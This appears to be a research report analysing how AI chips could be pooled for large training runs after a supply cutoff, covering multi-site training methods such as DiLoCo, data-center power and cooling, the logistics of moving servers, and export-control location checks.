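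Microsoft has built a network for much larger jobs. Dedicated fibre links its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also reaches the company's older AI supercomputers, so it is a working example of infrastructure for pooling. Microsoft has not published the speed of any training run across the two sites, but it can be roughly estimated.

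Epoch AI estimated the Wisconsin site's capacity at 446,000 H100e in mid-2026. Together with Atlanta's 770,000, that would make 1.2 million, slightly more than Colossus 2. If the assumptions of the 10-gigawatt design are scaled down to this size, the two sites would train a model of about 25 trillion parameters, processing a batch of 650 million tokens every eight seconds. In 2025 Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. If all of that were available between the two sites, each exchange would take about one second and training would take at most 12% longer.

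The result is much worse with batches of 63 million tokens. The two sites would take 1.8 seconds per batch, 0.8 to compute and one to exchange gradients, while Atlanta alone would take 1.2 seconds. At this batch size, linking the sites would speed up training only if most of the exchange ran during the computation.

Google Cloud says Google's clusters of more than a million TPUs can also span several sites, but its announcement did not report a finished training run on such a cluster.

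### Exchanging results less often

Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting each site make many updates on its own. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. One round works like this:

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different data for a set number of batches, updating the parameters after each one.
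3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones, which gives the total change it has made.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. A second update rule applies the average to the starting parameters, carrying over some of the direction of earlier rounds. All sites receive the result and begin the next round.

With 500 batches per round, the sites exchange a five-hundredth as much data as in ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used rounds of this length with only a small loss of quality. The loss occurs because the copies drift apart during each round, and averaging them does not produce the same model as training a single copy. Researchers are still working on better ways to combine the copies, as in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026).

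The original method reduces total traffic, but the sites still send the whole model at the end of each round while their chips sit idle. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times, so training continues during the transfer. It also compresses the numbers it sends to 4 bits each. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at about a hundredfold.

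Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, uses 24 fragments and sends one after each batch. It also lets slow islands fall behind without delaying the others. In a simulation with eight data centers, it needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training (Douillard 2026). Google also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2–5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have been on those links.

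The same schedule would greatly reduce the fibre needed for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run. A twenty-fourth of the model is about 48 terabits, so sending it during each 4.8-second batch requires 10 terabits per second. Patel and colleagues say a modern fibre pair typically carries 20 to 60 terabits per second.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronisation further by having sites mix their parameters only approximately, so their copies of the model stay similar but not identical. The chips spend much less time waiting, and in the experiments the model learned about as well as with DiLoCo, though slightly less well in some cases.

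Estimates of the quality loss vary. Epoch AI cites experiments from 2025 in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every doubling of the number of sites cut effective compute by the same factor, 23 equal sites would do the work of about 12 or 13, and four would do the work of three.

The newer results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares training on eight islands with ordinary training for a 5-billion-parameter model. The average scores with the islands were 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Losing a third of the compute should have lowered the text average by a little over one point, because ordinary training with about 20 times as much compute raised it by ten points in the same set of experiments. The real loss of compute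 with eight islands was therefore probably well below the earlier estimate of a third, at least for small models.

Nobody has published a test of these methods near frontier scale. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3×10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Li and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Meta considered only exact methods for its own runs, partly because approximate ones would make problems harder for its researchers to diagnose. They plan to consider approximate methods once those are ready for production.

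Low-communication training would also help a developer who could borrow chips for only part of the day. In one experiment, the Google team doubled the number of islands from four to eight for part of a run while keeping total computation the same, and training took 25% less time. Ordinary training took 2% longer with the same extra chips, because copying the model to them and exchanging gradients over slow links added time.

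### Training over the public internet

Several small companies use similar methods to train models on computers that belong to many different owners. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way. The computers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising, so communication took up about 16% of the run.

| Run | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
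|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (in its own data center) | not published |

The three internet-based runs used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The largest used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about one three-hundredth the speed of a frontier data center.

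These projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the projects would struggle to attract enough chips. It is more optimistic about bandwidth, since developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic.

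These methods matter most for pooling the few million H100e that belong to smaller cloud companies and institutions. Many of their sites presumably have no dedicated fibre between them. With DiLoCo, each site would need enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Pluralis avoids this by spreading the layers over many computers, and it compresses the results that pass between them by a factor of up to 100.

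### Reinforcement learning at a distance

Distance matters less in reinforcement learning because the chips that generate attempts do not have to synchronise with one another. They can also work from a slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates behind.

Sending back the text they produce takes little bandwidth. If each of Beam's 100 million attempts had 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes each, the total would be 4 terabytes. Sending that over the four weeks would take an average of 13 megabits per second, which is less than many home internet connections can upload.

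Updating the remote copies of the model requires sending more data. A model with 500 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 500 gigabytes, which would take 13 minutes to send over a 5 Gb/s link or 40 seconds over a 100 Gb/s link. The remote chips can keep generating attempts with the old copy in the meantime. In pretraining, by contrast, a site has to exchange a gradient of similar size every few seconds.

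Prime Intellect has tried training across distant sites on a modest scale. Its INTELLECT-2 project used reinforcement learning on more than 800 computers to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The computers generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. If a frontier run had the same proportions, four-fifths of its reinforcement learning compute could be at distant sites. The remaining fifth would need a well-connected cluster, and so would pretraining.

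### Why a single site is still easier

Epoch AI concludes that training across distant sites is feasible, but developers will prefer a single large campus as long as they can find enough power for one. A single campus is simpler to run and would still be suitable if a future training method required more communication. In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued that companies' enthusiasm for giant data centers was a sign that splitting a run makes training much less efficient.

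That argument is much weaker after a supply cutoff. The companies building those data centers expected to fill them with new chips. Without new chips, a developer can create a larger site only by moving old ones.

Reliability is a stronger objection, because every long link is another part that can fail. Epoch AI expects damaged data to add only about a millisecond to each exchange, while Li and colleagues found that lost packets could slow training substantially. The two calculations assume different repair methods. Epoch AI assumes the network resends only the damaged packet, over one section of the ring. The Meta simulation by Li and colleagues used a common protocol that resends the lost packet and everything after it. Better network software could therefore reduce the slowdown, and Li and colleagues suggest sending extra data in advance so that the receiver can repair small gaps itself.

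Running several sites as one also requires complicated software for scheduling jobs, saving progress and recovering from failures. Google and Meta already have such software, so this would be a smaller obstacle for them than for a developer trying it for the first time during a shortage.

Access to fibre varies greatly by location. Digging the trench is most of the cost of a new route, so builders in the United States often lay hundreds or thousands of fibre pairs at once and leave many unused. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most American cities still had plenty of spare fibre. In some cities abroad, even a hyperscaler might get only two to four pairs. New routes between states also need permits, which can take a long time to get.

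Unused fibre still needs equipment at both ends. For distances of up to about 500 kilometres, some modules plug straight into ordinary data center switches. Longer routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometres, as well as specialised telecoms equipment, which was already scarce in 2026.

Companies that have already built networks between their sites would have a large advantage. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for its AI sites, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other uses. Microsoft could start training one model across the sites it has already connected without waiting for new fibre. A developer who rented chips from several smaller companies would probably have to use the distant chips to generate reinforcement-learning attempts, or accept the risks of low-communication training.

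## Power and buildings for a pooled cluster

Every installed accelerator already has electricity and cooling where it stands, so linking sites by fibre creates almost no new demand. Moving the chips to one site also leaves total electricity use almost unchanged, but that site's transformers and transmission lines have to carry a load that was previously spread across many sites.

Merging clusters requires some extra power for network equipment. By Epoch AI's figures, IT equipment outside the servers, including switches, adds 14% to the servers' power use. In the earlier example, joining four clusters with 64-port switches took about 40% more switches, which would raise power use by less than 6%.

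Training may also use the chips more heavily than their previous work did. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers consume 60–80% of their power capacity on average, partly because of idle time. A long training run could push a site above that range, but its owner has already built the site to handle peak power demand.

### Power per unit of computing capacity

Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.112 million H100e, which gives:

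946 MW ÷ 1.112 million H100e ≈ 0.85 kW per H100e

Two other large sites, Stargate Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, have 0.81 and 0.83 kW of power per H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle has more power than any other known site, 1,037 megawatts, but only 818,000 H100e, or 1.27 kW per H100e. Its ratio is higher because its Trainium2 chips perform fewer operations per watt than Blackwell chips. Epoch AI often infers a site's chip count from its power, so these ratios are not independent measurements.

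Older Nvidia fleets need a different calculation, which starts from the power rating of a single chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.14 to cover the network and other IT equipment:

700 W × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 1.22 kW per H100

The multipliers come from Blackwell racks and may not fit H100 servers exactly. Adding another 40% for cooling and other building loads would bring 100,000 H100s to 171 megawatts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI (the American power industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, puts the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus at around 150 megawatts, 12% less.

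Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, so the same method gives 0.70 kW per chip. Each A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, so the power per H100e is 2.2 kW. In a run that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, an A100 counts for half as much, and the figure doubles to 4.4 kW.

The table applies these ratios to a cluster of two million H100e. The last column adds cooling and other building loads at 30%, the average for the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list.

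| Chips | IT power per H100e (kW) | IT power for 2 million H100e (GW) | Total power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, as at Colossus 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| H100 | 1.22 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Trainium2, as at New Carlisle | 1.27 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| A100 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The A100 row is hypothetical, because there are far too few A100s to build such a cluster. The other rows describe a plausible goal. When Epoch AI launched its data center list in 2025, it projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100e within two years if trends continued.

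No site running today could hold two million H100e, even if all the chips were Blackwells. Blackwells would need 1.6 times the IT power of New Carlisle, and H100s would need 2.4 times as much. The load would also be very large for a local utility. According to EPRI, the first Colossus cluster drew 5% of the peak demand of Memphis's utility, which implies a peak of about 3 gigawatts. Two million H100e of Blackwells would need nearly three-quarters of that peak.

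A developer short of power could instead replace old chips at a site with newer ones from elsewhere, if the building can take the new racks. Blackwell chips deliver 43% more capacity than H100s from the same power. The displaced H100s could go to the site the Blackwell chips came from, but that site could power only about 70% of them.

### Whether chips or power held back growth in 2026

How much powered space a cutoff would leave empty depends on whether chips or powered buildings were scarcer beforehand. If chips had been waiting for buildings, construction would first catch up with the backlog, so space would start to stand empty much later than if buildings had been waiting for chips.

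In 2024 and 2025 power was a more common limit than chip supply. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (March 2025) assumed that electricity was the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip production has since become the tighter constraint. It quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, who said in January 2026 that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". In March 2026 Natarajan Ramachandran, a product director at Broadcom, said that TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity and that this had choked the supply chain for 2026.

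Wei was partly repeating what buyers had told him. In the transcript of TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he says cloud companies had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and wanted TSMC to concentrate on chips. TSMC had also looked at supplies of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and Wei reported no problems with them.

TSMC benefits when investors believe that demand for its chips is secure, so its assurances deserve some caution. Its customers' behaviour is better evidence. CNAS cites reports that Nvidia and Broadcom asked TSMC for more capacity and that TSMC turned them down. The two companies would have had little reason to ask if their buyers could not power more chips. CNAS also notes that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. This is weaker evidence because the rental price also covers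 a building and electricity, so a shortage of chips, buildings or electricity would raise it.

Later reports were more mixed. In June, Wei listed power, chips and equipment as bottlenecks, according to *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026). NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation because of a shortage of electrical equipment.

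By October TSMC had sent staff to the United States to check on construction and power. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) reports that, as of June, only half of the American data centers due to start operating in 2026 were under construction. Even so, TSMC said that month that demand exceeded supply after accounting for power and its customers' finances. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*).

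Buildings can be late while chips are scarce if companies planned more buildings than the available chips could fill. The constraint also varies by company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, whereas OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. CNAS adds that a company expecting a power shortage will invest less in securing chips, which tends to keep the supplies of power and chips roughly matched. Few large buildings would therefore probably have power but no chips on the day of a cutoff. Most of the surplus would come from buildings still under construction at that point.

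### Buildings for chips that never arrive

No public list covers every AI data center under construction, but chip sales give a rough idea of the total. The estimated 8.9 million H100e sold in the third quarter of 2026 need about 7.6 gigawatts of IT power, at 0.85 kW each. Buyers who expected deliveries to continue at that rate would need about 30 gigawatts of new capacity over the following year. The AI data centers already running have only slightly more, about 33 gigawatts judging by the sites on Epoch AI's list.

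Chips sold before the cutoff would fill the first of these buildings. About 14 million H100e were awaiting installation in early December 2026, by the earlier estimate, and they would take about 12 gigawatts. The amount left for pooling in the first year would depend mainly on how many buildings opened on time:

| Buildings opened in the first year | New IT power (GW) | Left after installing chips already sold (GW) | Surplus begins after |
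|---|---|---|---|
| All of those needed for expected deliveries | 30 | 18 | 5 months |
| Half of them | 15 | 3 | 9 months |

Eighteen gigawatts could power about 21 million H100e of Blackwell chips, far more than any developer is likely to gather at new sites. Three gigawatts could power 3.5 million H100e, still enough for the two-million-H100e cluster if the space were all at one site.

The true figure could be lower. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI capacity, so its 12 gigawatts of planned data centers would correspond to about 17 gigawatts worldwide. If half of that opened late, the chips already sold would fill everything that opened in the first year. But 17 gigawatts seems too low given the number of chips that buyers have installed in 2026, so the American figure probably leaves out many sites.

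The surplus would keep growing into the second year. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so buildings started just before a cutoff could still open 18 months or more after it. Some plans extend further, such as OpenAI's Stargate programme, which was expected to reach more than 9 gigawatts by 2029 but had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Sites where work had not begun would be the easiest to cancel.

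A single cluster also needs enough power at one site. Since mid-2024 the record for IT power at one data center has doubled every ten months. If that pace continued from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, the largest site would reach 1.7 gigawatts in about seven months and 2.4 gigawatts in about a year. One site could then power two million H100e of Blackwell chips by mid-2027, or the same capacity in H100s by the end of that year.

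Owners might not finish buildings they could not fill. Epoch AI estimates construction, land and utility works at $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and servers and networking at $26 billion. A building for two million H100e of Blackwell chips would therefore cost about $20 billion, and one for H100s about $29 billion. By stopping work, an owner could save whatever it had not yet spent. Companies have paused construction before, as Microsoft did in January 2025 with the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. A developer planning to pool chips would have to commit early enough to keep its chosen site under construction, although it would no longer be spending money on new accelerators.

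The location of unused data center space would matter as much as the total amount. Large data centers open building by building, so some of the unused space would be next to clusters already in operation. Chips moved there could join the existing cluster over short links. An empty building hundreds of kilometres away would need either a long-distance connection to the cluster or enough relocated chips to form its own.

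### Connections, transformers and turbines

Even with a surplus of buildings, a developer could not get power wherever it wanted. Works in Progress argues that the United States is short of grid connections rather than energy. Before a large new user or power plant can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of electricity and whether the lines need upgrading. The median wait for a power plant was under 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55. Data centers that build their own power supply avoid some of this delay, but most new sites still need a connection eventually.

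A cutoff would shorten the queue for grid connections if companies withdrew projects they could no longer fill with chips, but each approval applies to a particular place. Capacity reserved for a cancelled site in Texas would not help a campus in Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio paused new data center connections because its grid could not absorb them, according to NYU DRI. Sites that are already connected would be the most useful.

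They would also need to have their transformers, which reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level a data center can use. NYU DRI says delivery used to take 24 to 30 months and now takes four to five years. Operators could take transformers from abandoned projects, but large ones are often built for a particular site and are difficult to move.

Gas turbines can power a site before its grid connection is ready. xAI used gas generators at Colossus while it waited for the utility to supply the full 300 megawatts. But turbines, like transmission lines and transformers, are scarce, and the shortage will probably last several more years, according to Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*. Turbines delivered to a cancelled data center might be available after a cutoff, but the new site would need a gas supply and an air-quality permit.

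Some kinds of chip cutoff would also disrupt the supply of this equipment. China is the largest producer of transformers, switchgear and other gear for connecting data centers to the grid. An earthquake in Taiwan would leave that supply largely intact, but a war that ended trade with China would cut off American buyers just as they were trying to finish their buildings. If American export controls stopped chip supplies to developers in China, those developers could still buy electrical equipment at home, so their main shortage would be chips.

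A cutoff with another cause could slow construction less. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of computing capacity but could delay data centers.

A new cluster needs a full set of cooling equipment, though cooling is less of a concern for chips that stay where they are. Backup generators may be easier to do without, because an outage only delays a training job, while at a site serving users it interrupts their service. At the largest AI data centers, backup generators increasingly cover much less than the site's peak demand.

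### Spare capacity on the American grid

Power systems have enough generating capacity to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A 2025 Duke University study, described in CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, estimated that the existing American system could therefore supply 76 gigawatts of new demand from users such as data centers, if those users could reduce their consumption when the grid was under strain. The reductions would average 0.25% of what they could otherwise use in a year.

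That is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year, although most reductions would be partial and spread over more hours. The most common reliability standard for data centers allows only 1.6 hours of downtime a year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*.

Training can tolerate temporary power cuts more easily than services for users can. The developer can save the model's state, reduce power or stop the run, and resume a few hours later. Losing 0.25% of the year to these cuts would matter little compared with hardware failures, which took up 3–5% of the time in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The developer would need a contract in which the utility provides a faster connection in return for the right to reduce the cluster's power.

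However, the 76 gigawatts are spread across the country, and the estimate covers generating capacity at peak demand, not whether the lines into any one place could carry an extra 2 gigawatts. Spare capacity would therefore be easier to use in smaller amounts, by adding chips at sites that already have a suitable connection and linking those sites for training.

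## Moving accelerators between data centers

A developer could move 100,000 H100s between American data centers in a little over 300 truckloads. The driving would take only days, but installing, cabling and testing the servers would take weeks or months, and the chips would do no useful work in the meantime. Linking the two sites by fiber usually loses less computing time.

### From one building to the other

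The operator first has to stop or move whatever is running on the machines. A training job can save its state and stop within minutes, but a service with users has to move to other servers before anyone unplugs the old ones. Technicians then erase the drives and disconnect the power, the network cables and, in liquid-cooled racks, the coolant hoses.

The table gives rough estimates for a batch of several hundred H100 servers going by road within one country.

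| Stage | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take work off the servers | Minutes for training, months for some live services | Software still depends on the old site |
| Erase the drives | Hours | User data leaves the building |
| Disconnect and pack | 1–3 days | Bent connectors, coolant leaks |
| Drive to the new site | 1–3 days | Shocks, theft |
| Install and re-cable | 1–3 weeks | Wrong connections, overheating |
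| Test and repair | 3 days to 2 weeks | Faults that appear only under load |

Each server would therefore be out of service for about two to six weeks.

Installation and testing take longest because so many small things can be wrong. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, by the AI company Imbue, describes setting up 511 new servers with 4,088 H100s. About 10% of the servers failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as bad power supplies and missing internal wires. Technicians had to reseat fragile cables between the casing and the GPUs in about a quarter of the servers. The wiring plan for the top layer of the network also mistakenly produced eight separate networks instead of one. The cluster had more than 12,000 connections, and a single unreliable one could slow the whole training run. One of the tests could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a fault.

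Servers that have already run for a year or two might be more reliable than new ones. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) reports that faulty network cables and GPUs that the server fails to detect are most common early in a server's life. A relocated server's weakest parts will already have failed and been replaced, but trucking and reinstalling it could loosen cables and cards again.

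Damage in transit would be more serious after a supply cutoff because the owner might not be able to replace a destroyed server, even though insurance would pay for it. If 1% of the chips in a move of 100,000 H100s broke beyond repair, the world would have 1,000 fewer H100s.

### H100 servers, NVL72 racks and custom systems

How hard accelerators are to move depends on the type of hardware. The table compares the DGX H100, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, with the NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

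| | DGX H100 server | NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (H100e) | 8 | About 180 |
| Weight | 130 kg, or 191 kg packed | 1,360–1,500 kg |
| Power | 10.2 kW, or 40.8 kW for a rack of four | 120–140 kW |
| Cooling | Air | Mostly liquid |
| Electricity | 200–240 V AC | AC to the rack's power shelves, 54 V DC inside |

The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. The lower weight figure for the NVL72 comes from TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, and its internal voltage comes from Gigabyte's *DLB2-CB1*. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists a power of 125–135 kW for Supermicro's version, and *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026) lists 132–140 kW for the newer model.

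Nvidia ships each DGX H100 boxed on its own pallet, so a few people with a server lift can handle one. An NVL72 rack is better moved whole, because taking it apart would mean reassembling the cable cartridges at the back that connect its 72 chips. Movers need a route for the whole rack with ramps, elevators and floors that can carry about 1.4 tonnes over a small area.

For the same computing capacity, though, there is much less NVL72 hardware to move. Blackwell chips with a combined capacity of 100,000 H100e fit in about 560 racks, or fewer than 50 truckloads at twelve racks per truck.

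Google and Amazon design TPU and Trainium systems mainly for their own buildings, and publish much less about weight and electrical supply. Amazon joins 64 Trainium2 chips into one unit. Each unit would draw about 56 kW, including its share of the network's power, based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, so many buildings could probably handle the power density. TPUs would be harder to move, because Google would have to keep each matched set of racks together and rebuild their grid of direct links at the new site. Another company would also need Google's software and network equipment, so moving TPUs makes sense mainly between Google's own sites.

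### Whether the new building suits the chips

Older air-cooled servers may be a poor fit for the newest data centers, which remove most heat with liquid. In a GB300 NVL72 rack, liquid carries away 118 kW and air only 18 kW, according to Lenovo. A hall built for 100 of these racks has 13.6 MW of power but needs only 1.8 MW of air cooling. With no more air cooling than that, it could power about 10,700 air-cooled H100s but cool only about 1,400.

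To use the rest of the power, the owner would have to add fans and heat exchangers that transfer heat from the air to the building's water loop. Under Nvidia's guideline, a rack of four DGX H100s needs about 180 cubic metres of air a minute. The owner could also spread the servers over more racks, but that takes more floor space and longer cables. Nvidia's reference guide for these systems (NVIDIA, 2023) limits InfiniBand cables to 50 metres between a server and its first switch, and 500 metres between switches.

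Some H100s don't have this problem. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* describes liquid-cooled racks of 64 H100s at xAI's first Memphis site. Those racks would suit a newer hall much better.

Many older buildings have no water supply for NVL72 racks. Supermicro sells units that take heat from the rack's liquid and blow it into the room. Meta's traditional data centers lack liquid cooling, so the company put 72 Blackwell chips in each pair of racks and flanked the pair with four racks of cooling equipment (Meta, 2025). The six racks together draw about 140 kW, or 23 kW per rack position, close to the 20 kW of a rack with two H100 servers. This arrangement works in an ordinary hall, but two-thirds of the rack positions hold no chips.

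Floors can also be too weak. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, a guide from an installation company, puts the load under an NVL72 at 1,875 kilograms per square metre, nearly twice what a standard raised floor can bear. Owners can spread the weight with steel plates or put the racks on a concrete slab.

Future buildings may also differ in voltage. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to supply racks with 800-volt direct current. H100 servers take 200–240 volts of alternating current, so a hall wired only for the 800-volt system would need extra conversion equipment to run them.

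Converting a data center's cooling is slow enough that companies have redesigned hardware to avoid it. Meta had no time to change the cooling for its first large H100 clusters, so it altered the servers to work with air. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta also starts planning power for a new generation of chips 6 to 12 months before they go on general sale. Moving existing chips could take less planning, because engineers would already know how much power the chips draw.

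### Sacramento, Memphis and Meta's five data centers

The best-known server move of recent years involved ordinary servers, which Twitter (now X) moved out of a Sacramento data center in late 2022. The site held about 5,200 of the company's racks, each weighing around 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes). According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day*, a manager said the company needed six to nine months to leave safely, partly because the rooms in Portland that would receive the servers had different power densities and needed upgrades. Musk gave the staff 90 days, then went to Sacramento and started unplugging racks himself.

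His team loaded the racks onto trucks without crating them. The drives still held user data. The team had learned too late that it had to erase them, and the erasing software was not working anyway. The team padlocked the trucks, and the racks reached Portland.

Software caused more trouble than transporting the servers. Days after the disconnection, Twitter had an outage of several hours that affected more than 10,000 American users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter reportedly closes Sacramento data center as part of cost-cutting initiative* (2022). People familiar with Twitter's systems thought the Sacramento site could have made the outage less severe by serving as a backup. Musk later said that Twitter's code had 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento, and he told the BBC that the shutdown had been "quite catastrophic" (Fortune (2023)). This kind of failure is less likely in a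 cluster used only for training, because fewer live services depend on it. But its chips depend on one another far more than Twitter's servers did, so re-cabling and testing would be harder.

In its largest clearance, Meta emptied five working data centers that stood side by side and filled them with a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. Converge Digest reports that it did this to get enough power and cooling in one place. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, quotes Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president, on how the company did it. Staff moved thousands of racks weighing about 1,000 pounds each. To work faster, Meta redesigned its loading docks, built robots to carry the racks and designed packaging that needed no crates. It also quadrupled the network capacity in the buildings and dug trenches for fibre between them.

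The whole project took "a matter of months". Meta moved other racks out, and the H100s came in afterwards. The case is still encouraging for pooling, because it suggests a hyperscaler short of space could clear conventional servers out of existing buildings and bring accelerators in.

xAI's first cluster in Memphis is the best guide to how fast installation can go. xAI and Nvidia built the facility and its 100,000-GPU system in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024). Only some of the GPUs may have been running by then. Adding roughly 100,000 more took another 92 days or so (Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*), which is an average of about 1,090 GPUs, or 136 servers, a day. This was new equipment with its suppliers closely involved. Used servers from several sites would probably go in more slowly.

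### Moving 100,000 H100s or linking them

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s at one site and wants to combine them with another 100,000 elsewhere. Moving one cluster means transporting 12,500 servers, which weigh about 2,400 tonnes when packed. About 40 servers in Nvidia's boxes fit on the floor of a standard 16-metre trailer without stacking, so the move takes about 310 truckloads. Each load weighs less than 8 tonnes, so the trailers run out of floor space before they reach their weight limit.

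At four to a rack, the servers fill about 3,100 racks at the new site. Lockwood reports in *Meta's H100 clusters* that Meta's early H100 clusters had two servers to a rack, and at that density these servers would need 6,250 racks. At Imbue's ratio of connections to GPUs, the cluster needs about 300,000 connections. If the servers had Imbue's fault rates, 1,250 would fail to boot and about 3,100 would need internal cables reseated.

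The computing time lost is the number of chips multiplied by the days each is out of service. If the developer moves 100,000 chips in batches and each is out for 30 days, the loss is 3 million chip-days. Chips that arrive early can do smaller jobs until the rest are ready. If the whole cluster stops for 92 days, the time xAI took to add its second 100,000 GPUs, the loss is 9.2 million chip-days.

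Linking the sites costs almost nothing at the start, because the chips can keep working while crews install the fibre equipment. The cost comes later, as a small loss of speed on every day of joint training. A move therefore breaks even after:

**days of training = chips moved × days out of service ÷ (chips in the joint run × share of speed lost by linking)**

| Share of speed lost by linking | Break-even if each chip is out for 30 days | Break-even if each chip is out for 92 days |
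|---|---|---|
| 4% | 375 days | 1,150 days |
| 11% | 136 days | 418 days |
| 56% | 27 days | 82 days |

The 4% comes from Nvidia's small test between Chicago and Virginia. The 11% and 56% follow from the estimates for Microsoft's Fairwater sites with large and small batches, respectively, assuming the chips sit idle during each exchange.

For a single run of 100 days, moving the chips makes sense only if linking the data centers works badly. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of moving, because it leaves out broken chips and the cost of converting the building. In a cutoff lasting several years, a one-time loss of 30 days per chip would matter less, and a developer might prefer one large site even if the link caused only a 4% loss.

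Moving the chips could also be the only way to pool them. The long-range optical modules needed to link data centers might be unobtainable after a disruption in Taiwan, whereas operators can move short-range modules and switches along with the servers. Other chips might be in buildings that had lost power, or at small sites with no suitable fibre.

Renting a cluster that is already large enough avoids both costs. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI still owns.

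### Borders and building owners

American export rules make moving chips abroad much harder than moving them within the United States. A licence to ship advanced chips to one country does not let the owner send them on to another. In November 2026 Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack at a Chinese data center to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025 (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). How the rack got to Shanghai is still unconfirmed. Even a large liquid-cooled rack can evidently be moved across borders, but one rack holds only about 180 H100e.

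Moves over longer distances would be easier to detect. Nvidia intends to require location checks from smaller cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)). The research centre CSET estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they would reveal most moves to another country but not a move across town.

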